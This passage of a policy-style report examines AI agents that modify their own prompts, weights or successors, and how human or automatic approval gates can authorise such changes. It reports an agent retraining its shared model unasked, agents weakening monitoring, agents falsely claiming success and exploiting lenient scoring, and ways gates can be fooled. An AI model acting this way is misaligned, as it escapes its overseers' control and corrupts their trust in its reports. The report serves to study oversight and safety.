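| General, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. The first three benchmark scores fell by between 2.7 and 11.6 points, which a company might miss if it tested only a few dozen requests. On RedCode, the coding models went from refusing less than a third of the time to almost never refusing.

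The results can't show how much of the loss came from the models generating their own data. Training on data that people had chosen might also have weakened the refusals, if nothing in it rewarded safe behaviour. The models were also small and far from safe at the start. A larger model with more thorough safety training might lose less, or it might lose more because it starts out safer.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* also reports results for SEAgent, an agent that learns to operate a computer from its own experience. On a set of risky computer tasks, the share in which it did something unsafe rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose in eight of ten categories, including phishing websites, where it went from 18.2% to 71.4%. It stayed at zero for social media and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for tasks involving CAPTCHAs. Judging by the percentages, some categories probably had only about a dozen tasks,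 so the overall figure is more reliable than the figure for any one category.

Some of the increase may come from greater skill. An agent that often clicks the wrong button will fail at both safe and unsafe tasks, and if it learns to click the right one, it will complete more of both. Completing more unsafe tasks would still be a problem for the user, so a company can't assume an agent is as safe as before just because its attitude to risk hasn't changed.

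### An agent that replaced its own model

In all these experiments, researchers had set up the self-improvement process. In September 2026, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the AI security company Irregular, described an agent that changed its model without being instructed to. Irregular had built a system that used two copies of the same open-weights model. One powered an application that translated plain English into an invented database language called kelp, and the other powered a coding agent that maintained the application.

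The application got none of its test queries right at first. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that the model was one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and that Irregular told the agent users kept getting wrong answers to kelp queries and instructed it to "Make sure it handles them." Irregular also told the agent it had full access to the command line, but its instructions did not mention training, weights or replacing the model.

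The agent concluded that the model was causing the problem. It trained the model further and deployed the new version, which changed both the application and every later copy of the agent. The copy that did the work kept its old weights while it was running, so in this report's terms, the agent had chosen its own successor.

This was a fairly sensible way to fix the application, since the model had no knowledge of an invented language and training is a standard way to add it. But the person who asked for the repair might not have expected it to change the coding agent too. If the database company ran its agent and its customer helpline on one model, a similar repair to the helpline could change how the agent handles deletions, and the staff responsible for the database might not know.

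Irregular varied the conditions and found several that mattered:

- Agents were more likely to propose training when they had access to the model's weights and to training tools.
- They were less likely to propose it when there was a clear way to fix the application itself.
- More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested changing the model.
- Agents were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

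A company can control the first two conditions. The last offers some protection for now, but this protection is likely to weaken as agents become better at engineering.

The new model could also contain things nobody meant to put there. Irregular had planted six made-up secrets in the training data. According to TechRadar, the updated model could reproduce three of them (a fake access key, an email address and a home address) without access to the original data. In another test, training that the agent carried out removed a refusal the model had previously learned, which affected every service and agent that used the model. Testing only kelp queries would have missed both changes, because the application would have appeared to work better.

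Irregular's experiment shows that an ordinary maintenance request can lead to self-modification, but not how often this happens. The company designed the environment so that the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means to deploy a new model. An agent that uses a model through another company's online service usually can't edit the weights. The risk is greatest for organisations that run their own models and use the same one for several jobs. Irregular says this is becoming more common as organisations try to reduce costs and keep control of their data.

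## Which changes need authorisation, and what counts as giving it?

The clearest statement of the authorisation rule predates these experiments. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West agreed on five red lines, limits that no AI system should cross, at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao among the signatories. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the meeting, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

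### What the red line covers

The words "be able to" make the red line stricter than the authorisation rule. If the database agent can write to its own prompt file, it crosses the red line even if it never touches the file. The stricter rule is easier to check, because engineers can find out who has write access to a file but not what an agent will later decide to do. The signatories also put the burden on developers to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems won't cross the lines.

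The red line also covers successors that are exact copies or "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so an agent can't avoid the rule by building a better agent instead of changing its own code. But it doesn't cover weaker successors. Suppose the database agent trains a small model only to decide which accounts are old. The red line permits this because the small model can do far less than the agent, even though it now makes the decisions that matter most to customers. The authorisation rule requires approval because the small model has taken over part of the agent's job.

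"Improve" leaves a similar gap because it excludes edits that make an agent worse, and often nobody knows whether an edit will make the agent better or worse until they test it. The word also covers trivial changes, such as saving a date format.

The requirement for "approval and assistance" sets two conditions. A manager who approves a training run but leaves all the work to the agent has given approval without assistance. The statement doesn't define assistance, which could mean carrying out the training or merely paying for the computers. A person who does a real share of the work sees the change as it develops and slows the process to a human pace, which makes it safer. Mint quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, as saying that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. People decide on that work and do much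 of it, so it doesn't cross the red line. It is less clear whether it would if people only started the process and read a summary at the end.

Finally, the statement doesn't specify which human has to approve. A customer could tell the database agent to upgrade itself, but the company would not want that to count as approval. The World Economic Forum (2025) avoids the word "human" by listing "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line, but somebody still has to decide what counts as authorisation. The signatories in Beijing called for methods to put their red lines into practice before systems could cross them. For a company with one agent, that means deciding which changes need approval and who can give it.

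### Seven kinds of change

The table compares the places where the database agent could change itself.

| Change | How long it lasts | What it affects | How easily staff can reverse it | How easily staff can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory note | Until someone deletes it | Tasks in which the agent retrieves it | Easily | Easily, unless there are thousands |
| Prompt | Until someone replaces it | Every task | Easily, if they keep old versions | Easy to read, but its effects are hard to predict |
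| Tool | Until someone removes it | Tasks that use it, and other agents that share it | Usually easily | They can read and test the code |
| Permission | Until someone withdraws it | Everything the new access reaches | Easily, but not what the agent did with it | Very easily, often one line |
| Weights | Until someone restores the old ones | Every service that uses the model | Easily, if they kept a copy | Only through tests |
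| Training data | As long as any model trained on it is in use | Every model trained on it | They may have to retrain the model | Each example is readable, but the combined effect is hard to see |
| Successor | As long as it runs, and longer if it builds others | All the work it takes over | Harder as other systems come to rely on it | Only through tests |

A change can look safe by one criterion and dangerous by another. Staff can read a new permission in a few seconds and withdraw it just as fast, but the agent may already have used it to delete an archive. If staff replace a model's weights and keep a copy of the old ones, they can restore the old model in minutes, but they could examine the new weights for a year without learning what the model will do.

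When a manager approves a class of changes, nobody will review the individual changes in it. That is reasonable if the worst change in the class would be tolerable and a simple program can tell whether a change belongs to the class. "A date format from this list of four" meets both conditions, but "useful notes about customers" fails the second because the agent would have to decide what is useful.

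Whether to review changes singly also depends on how much time review takes. If a share h of the changes in a class is harmful, each harmful one takes L to repair, and a reviewer who recognises every harmful change needs time k for each review, then reviewing them one by one is worthwhile when

hL > k

Suppose a review takes two minutes. If one note in a thousand is harmful and a harmful note takes an hour to fix, each review saves an average of 0.06 minutes of repair work, so reviewing every note wastes time. If one permission request in a hundred is harmful and a harmful request takes 40 hours to fix, each review saves an average of 24 minutes.

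On this basis, a company could reasonably approve these changes as classes:

- Notes that fill in fixed fields, such as a date format or a preferred language.
- Edits to the part of the prompt that governs tone and layout, if the rules on when to ask are in a separate file that the agent can't write to.
- Tools that only read data and that pass a set of tests.

The organisation should approve each change of the remaining kinds individually. These include any new permission, any tool that can delete records or send messages, and any edit to the rules on when the agent must ask. They also include new weights and successors, because each one could affect every task and staff can judge them only by testing. Nobody can read a million training examples, so the manager would approve the data's source and selection method, then check a sample.

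Approved classes of change need to be reviewed again when the system around them changes. Suppose the company has allowed the agent to write free-text notes about customers' preferences because they are only text. Later it approves a tool that reads the notes and runs any commands it finds in them. Each approval was sensible at the time, but together they let the agent write and run its own programs without asking.

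### What makes an authorisation explicit

Suppose the database manager records this decision: "I approve version 14 of the account-matching script, which I have seen tested on 2,000 records, for use on the accounts table until 30 June." The decision satisfies five conditions that an authorisation should meet to count as explicit.

She gave authorisation beforehand. If the agent installs the script and reports it afterwards, she can only accept or reverse a change that has already affected customers, and she will be reluctant to undo it if it seems to be working.

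The approval covers one version of one script and specifies where the agent may use it. A program can enforce this by computing a fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes, and refusing to install any file whose fingerprint doesn't match. Without this check, the agent could make one last improvement to the script after approval and run a version nobody had approved.

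Her authorisation is informed because she knows what the script does and how it performed in the test. If the agent had told her only that the script was faster, and not that it skips the check for recent orders, she would have agreed to something other than what she got.

She is also entitled to give it, because she is responsible for the accounts table. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, shows how a developer can define who has this authority. It ranks instructions by their origin: OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer who built the application, then the user. Tool outputs and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default, so an agent could not approve a change by finding its own earlier note to go ahead. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add an exception from October 2025 that sometimes lets a model treat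 a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. This exception is too loose for self-modification, where a false record of permission could pass as a relevant output, though it may be sensible for an installation guide.

Ranking messages also doesn't establish who wrote them. The *Model Spec* acknowledges that a model working through a developer's application can't tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The scaffold therefore has to check the manager's identity, for example by requiring her to log in and approve the change on a page that the agent can't write to.

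Finally, the manager can revoke her approval before it ends on 30 June and restore version 13. But withdrawing approval for training data does little once a model has learned from the data. Approval for changes like this is close to final, so she has more reason to take her time before giving it.

An instruction such as "fix it" fails most of these conditions, even when it comes from the right person, because it names an outcome and leaves the means to the agent. The manager may expect a corrected query while the agent plans a new model, as in Irregular's experiment. She can't have given informed approval to something she never considered. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, according to Reuters.

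Another drawback of treating "fix it" as permission is that an agent's authority would grow with each upgrade, without anybody at the company deciding to extend it. An agent that can only edit queries will respond by editing a query. If its successor can also train models and change permissions, the same instruction would authorise those actions too.

An instruction such as "fix it" can authorise ordinary repairs that staff can easily reverse. If a repair would change the agent itself, the agent needs further authorisation unless someone has already approved that change or the class it belongs to. A householder can ask a plumber to fix a leak without listing the tools he may use or approving each new washer, because they share a fairly clear idea of what the job includes. Both would expect him to ask before knocking down a wall. People have had little time to form such expectations about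 agents, and many who use them don't know that changing the model is possible.

### What regulators require

The EU AI Act already contains a form of class approval. Before a provider sells a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, it must show through a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. But changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

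A provider can plan for a recruitment system to adjust its weights within stated limits, and those adjustments need no new assessment. An unplanned change needs one if it affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the company that wants the change also approves it.

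Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation, as could happen if a recruitment system learned from the careers of people it had chosen. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override it and bring it to a halt in a "safe state". The Act doesn't define that state, and Article 14 doesn't require the system to fall back by itself when it is unsure.

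None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The duties would probably never apply to an agent that tidies customer accounts, because that is not a high-risk use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of class approval for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application to sell a device. The plan has three parts:

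- A description of the planned changes, including whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and on every device or only some.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests each new version must pass and the way the update reaches users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes might affect one another.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Suppose a program finds fractures on X-rays, and the manufacturer expects hospitals to buy new scanners. The plan could allow retraining on images from those scanners, provided the new version misses no more fractures than the old one on a fixed set of test images. Extending the program to find tumours would be outside the plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks for specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, which is close to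 the requirement that a program be able to check whether a change belongs to an approved class.

The FDA's approach shows that class approval can be suitable even for new weights, which no one can inspect. A fracture-detection program has one narrow job, so a good set of test images can reveal most of what matters. But no fixed test covers all of the thousands of different jobs a general-purpose agent does.

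China has so far been more explicit about the danger of AI self-improvement than about requiring approval for it. TC260, the influential standards body that publishes the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, wrote in September 2026 that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement. It said that whether AI may develop faster than people can anticipate and control "demands attention and vigilance". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the passage and notes that TC260 also lists deception and autonomous disobedience as risks. The passage doesn't require anyone to approve a change.

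The EU and US rules apply to the product, so they treat a change an agent makes to itself like one an engineer makes. This is sensible, since both affect an applicant or patient in the same way. But the rules assume that the company knows about the change, and if an agent modifies itself without asking, the company may not know there is anything to assess.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

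Company rules apply to far more systems than these laws do, and they cover how the model itself should behave. Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not influence the training, values or instructions of any AI model, including itself, in ways that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. (Its principals are Anthropic and the businesses and people it works for.) When Claude helps develop other models, it should shape them as instructed, rather than to preserve its own traits.

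Under the constitution, Claude should take special care before a destructive action, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. But it should also try to avoid long delays, for example by finding a way to ask while it continues with other work, or by making its choices easy to reverse.

The *Model Spec* addresses self-modification less directly. It forbids models from adopting goals of their own, such as preserving themselves, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power and credentials. That would rule out an agent retraining itself to survive, but it would not clearly rule out one retraining itself to finish a user's task, because the goal would then be the user's. The relevant rule in that case, which OpenAI added in September 2025, is that a model should act only within a scope of autonomy that the user has agreed to. OpenAI compares the model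 to a consultant with a written scope of work, but the user's agreement can be "explicit or implicit".

OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that a model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. It gives the example of a user who asks a model to clean up a desktop and finds that it has deleted every file. The model should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email, and prefer reversible ones. When two of OpenAI's highest-ranking rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. Those rules mostly forbid things, so doing nothing will rarely break one, but an agent that stops halfway through a database migration could still do harm.

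Neither company's text requires explicit authorisation for every important self-modification. Suppose an agent maintaining a translation program concludes, as Irregular's did, that the best repair is to retrain the model it shares with the program. The constitution requires it to judge whether the person who asked for the repair would have prohibited this, and the *Model Spec* requires it to judge whether that person implicitly agreed to it. A careful model would probably ask in both cases, but a model that misjudged people's wishes could sincerely conclude that it had permission. Under the authorisation rule, it would only have to check whether anybody had approved the retraining, and it would find that nobody had.

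These documents also describe behaviour the companies want but don't always get. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that the safety report for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, covers actions that destroy data but includes no clear test of whether the model stays within an agreed scope of autonomy. The latest *Model Spec* update in OpenAI's release notes, from August 2026, mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and honesty about what a model can do.

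### OpenAI on fully autonomous self-improvement

OpenAI has taken a clearer position on successors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, defines fully autonomous recursive self-improvement as AI systems independently driving successive generations of more capable AI. Lehane writes that this is not happening today and that the company should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". In a later post that month, OpenAI added that it does not yet know how to reach that point safely and can't assume that safety work will keep pace with capability.

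This commitment is narrower than the Beijing red line. It concerns systems that drive the whole process, so a company could automate most of the work and still comply as long as people kept some real part. OpenAI intends to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision, which may or may not include approving each change. A supervisor who can only watch a process and stop it has less control than one whose approval it needs to continue, because the process goes ahead if the first supervisor does nothing.

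Lehane does describe one gate. OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra before the model could be used more widely inside the company. A gate is useful at this point because a new model may start helping to build the next one long before any customer sees it.

OpenAI's statements also bear on who is entitled to approve a successor. A database manager can approve a better matching script on a company's behalf, but a far more capable general model would affect people who have no connection with its developer. OpenAI accepts that whether to continue should depend on "informed democratic choices" as well as on human control. In an essay on OpenAI's site, the company's chief scientist urged "extreme caution" and wrote that efforts inside the company would need to be joined by broader ones. In 2024, the signatories in Beijing had asked governments to register models and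 training runs above certain thresholds. Registration would let a government know about a successor, but would not by itself give anyone outside the company the power to refuse it.

### The Infinity Machine

A system released in October 2026 shows how one developer turned these ideas into code. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit for a quantum computer. It can also rewrite parts of itself. Ganesan, an independent researcher, divided it into two parts:

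- The genome holds everything the agent may change: its prompts, tools, skills and lessons from earlier work, and the procedure by which it proposes changes.
- The kernel holds everything that would let the agent alter its own grade: the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the gate. The agent can't write to it.

A second model, the meta agent, reads records of recent work and proposes one edit to the genome, with supporting evidence and a prediction of what the edit will improve. The kernel accepts the edit only if it changes at most 12 files, all of them in the genome. The edited agent must also score no more than 0.03 lower than before, on a scale from 0 to 1, on each of two sets of tasks, and cost no more than 1.5 times as much to run.

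Most edits that pass take effect without human review, but an edit that raises the score by more than 0.3 must wait for it. This rule delays the best results because an improvement that large may mean that the agent has found a way to cheat. Agents in this system exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually at the first opportunity.

In effect, Ganesan has approved a class of changes in advance. He knows the limits, a program enforces them, and he can restore any earlier version. The kernel excludes the worst cases by preventing any edit from changing the gate. But the size of a gain doesn't reliably show how much a change matters. An edit to the procedure for proposing edits could affect every later version, and it would take effect without review if it raised the score by 0.05. An edit that made the agent more careless would also pass if the carelessness didn't lower its scores.

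Small losses can also add up. If the kernel compares each edit with the version it would replace, ten accepted edits could together lower the score by 0.3, and five could raise the running cost to about 7.6 times the original (1.5⁵). A company using a similar gate should also compare each new version with a fixed early one. There is little evidence so far of how the gate performs over many edits. In the one attempt Ganesan reports, the system tried to adopt lessons it had written for itself, and the gate rejected them as too expensive. Several of the system's best results depended on changes he made by hand.

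The Infinity Machine also has an autonomous mode, in which it chooses a research problem and writes the program that will score the answers. Normally a person has to approve a scoring program that an agent has written. In autonomous mode, three automatic checks take that person's place:

1. The kernel runs the scoring program on at least four cases with known answers.
2. Another agent tries to construct wrong solutions that the scoring program accepts. If any get through, the program goes back for repair.
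3. When the search is over, an agent that has never seen the scoring program writes its own and evaluates the result. The kernel compares the two values.

The system then records that the approval was automatic and based on the checks. The checks did some good in three complete runs, each of which cost less than $10. The second check rejected a task because the record the system was trying to beat was out of date. But in one run the score was reversed, so worse solutions counted as better, and none of the checks detected this, possibly because two programs can agree on the length of a circuit while one of them wrongly rewards longer circuits. A person who read the task might have seen the mistake at once, or might also have missed it.

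By switching on autonomous mode, the operator approves every scoring program that passes the three checks, including any that are wrong. That is reasonable when the worst result is a wasted $10 and a mistaken report. It would be much less reasonable if the scoring program decided which changes the database agent could make to itself, because a program that scored changes backwards would select the most damaging ones.

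## Can the people who approve a change judge it?

Human approval protects a company only if the approver can tell a good change from a bad one, which depends partly on what she can inspect. If the database agent proposes a new account-matching script, the manager can read it or ask a programmer to. But new weights come as a file of several billion numbers, so she can only test the model that uses them.

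Tests only sample a model's behaviour. Suppose the new model handles 300 trial requests without doing any harm. A model that does harm in 1% of requests would pass that test about 5% of the time, and one that does harm in 0.1% would pass it 74% of the time. Even these figures assume that the trial requests resemble real ones.

Readable code can mislead an approver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, points out that approval prompts show commands but not their effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

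The person approving a change often sees only a score, not the code or weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* classifies 1,250 papers partly by who validates each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, software evaluates each change, while a person audits the results and controls deployment. In a closed loop, the system applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers fall into the human-on-the-loop category, where the person's decision is only as reliable as the software's scoring.

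That scoring can be badly wrong. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), researchers repaired the programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task, then rescored the same attempts. One robot controller's success rate on a task fell from 95% to 20%. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), on a self-improving detector of faked medical images, reports a five-character bug in the acceptance test that made the old and new versions tie every time, so every proposed change passed for a full batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code, so its scores did not reveal the problem.

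Even an accurate score can hide losses. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) compares two versions of a robot's controller on 119,920 matched trials. The new version succeeded in 681 trials that the old one had failed, but failed in 335 where the old one had succeeded. An approver who saw only the net gain of 346 would not know about the 335 new failures.

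### How small errors add up

If each approval has a 1% chance of letting through an unsafe change, and the errors are independent, the chance that n approvals let none through is 0.99ⁿ.

| Approvals | 1% chance of error each time | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Even a careful reviewer can have a 1% error rate. If one proposal in twenty is unsafe and she catches four out of five, she lets an unsafe change through in about 1% of her reviews. To have a 95% chance of making no mistake in 500 approvals, she would need an error rate of about 0.01%.

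Errors may also come in clusters. A manager who understands scripts but not permissions might make no mistakes for a year and then several in a week. Staff may notice an unsafe change and restore the old version, so such a change is not always a disaster. But a company that expects hundreds of changes should plan for some bad approvals.

### Can a gate keep the total risk finite?

With a fixed error rate, the expected number of unsafe approvals grows without limit. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate could avoid this by becoming stricter over time. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. The gate should satisfy both

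δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … = ∞

The limit on the δ's keeps the total risk finite. The requirement on the TPRs rules out a gate that avoids risk by eventually refusing everything.

A gate with δₙ = 0.01/n² would have a total risk of about 1.6%, however many changes it considered. But it can become this strict only by demanding better and better evidence, so it also rejects more safe changes. Scrivens shows that when safe and unsafe changes can produce the same evidence,

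TPRₙ ≤ C δₙ^β

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. To see why, let ℓ(x) be how many times likelier the evidence x is to come from a safe change than from an unsafe one. The chance of accepting a safe change is then the total, over all the evidence that the gate accepts, of ℓ(x) times the chance that an unsafe change produces x. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, separates this into a part that depends only on ℓ, which gives C, and a part that depends on how often unsafe changes get through, which gives δₙ^β.

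If β is 0.75, the example gate's TPRs shrink at least as fast as 1/n^1.5, so their sum is finite. On average, the gate would accept only a finite number of safe changes, even if it ran forever.

The proof covers risks that shrink like a power of n. If they shrink more slowly, for example like 1/(n ln² n), a gate can in principle meet both conditions. Scrivens therefore also calculates the largest expected number of safe changes that a gate could accept in N steps, if the δ's add up to B:

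N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Δ is the gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe changes, measured in standard deviations. The table uses N = 1,000 and B = 1, so each unsafe change has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting through.

| Gap Δ | How often a safe change scores better than an unsafe one | Most safe changes accepted, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 18 |
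| 2 | 92% | 138 |
| 3 | 98% | 464 |

Scrivens proposes proving changes safe instead of scoring them. Suppose engineers have shown that a version is safe by a margin m, and that moving its weights by a distance d alters its behaviour by at most L × d. Every version within a distance of m/L is then also safe, so a gate that accepts only those versions never accepts an unsafe one. In Scrivens's comparison over a million steps with a gap of 1, such a gate accepts about 500,000 changes, while one that relies on scores accepts at most 87.

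This comparison makes the proof-based gate look better than it is. All its accepted versions stay close to the original, so half a million acceptances may add up to little improvement unless engineers prove a new starting point safe. Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. "Safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had less than doubled. L was also estimated from a sample of possible changes, with a safety factor added. Nobody has a comparable margin for a requirement such as not deleting the wrong accounts.

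The limit on score-based gates also applies to people. A manager who approves or rejects changes based on a test report can't avoid it by being stricter. She can do much better with evidence that separates safe changes from unsafe ones more clearly, as the last row of the table shows. The limit matters little for a short series of changes. It may not apply if engineers restrict the agent in advance to changes they have already verified, which is a strong form of approving a class of changes. Scrivens's paper is a single-author preprint, though the inequality at its centre is standard.

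A very strict gate can also prevent a system from learning. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a synthetic experiment by Ma and Wu in which a very strict gate admitted none of a series of updates, while a less strict one admitted 31.6%. In separate runs, adopting every update led to better learning than using either gate.

### No automatic gate is always right

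Scrivens's limit comes from ambiguous evidence. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic gate that can read a proposed program in full could always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and accept nothing else.

They prove that it could not. Let p be a current program that fails its one task, and let q be a proposed replacement that works as follows:

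1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q fails the task.
3. If the gate rejects, q completes the task.

If the gate accepts q, it has accepted a program no better than p, and if it rejects q, it has rejected an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help if its error rate must stay at or below a third. Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones.

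The guarantee holds again if engineers limit both the number of proposals and the time for generating and running each one. The gate can then run every candidate to the time limit and return one that improves the score, if any does. Program q no longer works because the gate takes longer to test the candidates than q is allowed to run, so q can't get the gate's decision in time.

But the gate now guarantees only the score that a program achieves within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of versions whose measured score rises each time while their true score falls. With ten tasks it looks like this:

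| Version | Right within the limit | Right, but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| First | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Fifth | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each change speeds up one slow answer but makes another slow answer wrong. The approval gate detects only the speedup, so the change can pass without any program being designed to get around the gate.

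Moser and colleagues say that their theorems don't constrain a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program that must always finish. Human judgement could therefore help, but this doesn't show that it is reliable. An agent can't run the manager as part of its own code, but it may learn what she tends to approve. If she gives every version the same one-hour test, she will also miss slow losses like those in the table. She could find them by occasionally running a much longer test and comparing the current version with the original.

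### Do approvers read what they approve?

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of how people authorise AI tools, found that only 3 of 16 participants read permission prompts carefully and that 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is small, but the reports of damaged files show a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases, including 80 in which actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned off the prompts because a single session could produce hundreds of them.

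A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that anyone judged the requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The paper also describes a practitioner who turned down several requests, after which the agent kept trying other approaches, and it was unclear whether it still respected the boundary.

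Developers can reduce the number of prompts by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where mistakes do limited harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. At that rate, a manager who had been getting 100 prompts a day would get 16 and could spend more time on those about changes to the agent itself. This works only if engineers set up the sandbox correctly.

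Fewer prompts won't help enough if the agent proposes more changes than anybody can review. Suppose the manager can carefully review 12 changes a day, 2% of the changes are harmful, and she misses 10% of those. She will approve a harmful change about once every 42 working days. If the agent starts proposing 24 a day and she halves the time she spends on each, she might miss 30% of the harmful ones. She would then approve one about every seven working days, six times as often as before.

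People also have to maintain the tests they rely on. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes 123 rounds in which AI agents rewrote a simulated kitchen robot's software. Only people could change the tests, and they made about two repairs to the tests and surrounding system for every change that passed. One test counted an object as reached if the robot came within a fixed distance of it, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance. Changes kept passing, but the robot never completed its main task of putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge.

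### Separating the proposer from the judge

An agent that proposes a change should not also decide whether it worked. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that operate robots. When Claude Code failed a task, it claimed success 82.1% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex did so 70.9% of the time. A fresh judge, shown only the last camera images that the agents had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents working through a command line checked their work more than 99% of the time, yet many errors remained.

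An agent's own judge can do lasting damage if the agent keeps using it. Luo and colleagues recount a simulated robot experiment called SEAR, in which an agent saved a program for recognising success. The program later passed 699 attempts, but about 91% of them (roughly 636) were failures. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in similar runs without the saved program. A mistaken judge can cause this even if the agent doesn't cheat, because the agent learns from failures that were recorded as successes.

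A separate judge has drawbacks too, because it may know less about the change than the proposer does and becomes outdated as the system changes. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) reports that programs that had detected at least 94% of a robot's failures detected only 54% to 72% after the robot's controller improved. Revising the programs restored their performance, but somebody then has to judge the revision. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a revised judge can't be assessed solely by its own standards, since accepting more changes doesn't make it better.

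A company can deal with this by testing the judge on cases with known answers. *MedForge-RSI* describes a health check of this kind, which treats a round of testing as unreliable unless the system without the proposed change reproduces at least 70% of the predictions known to be correct. The same idea works for human approvers. Staff can occasionally put a change they know to be faulty into the manager's queue and measure how often she catches them.

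### Fewer and smaller changes

Making fewer changes reduces the accumulated risk. If each approval has a 1% chance of letting an unsafe change through, the chance of a year without one is 90% with ten approvals and 37% with a hundred. Small changes are also easier to read, and they leave staff fewer possible causes to investigate when something goes wrong.

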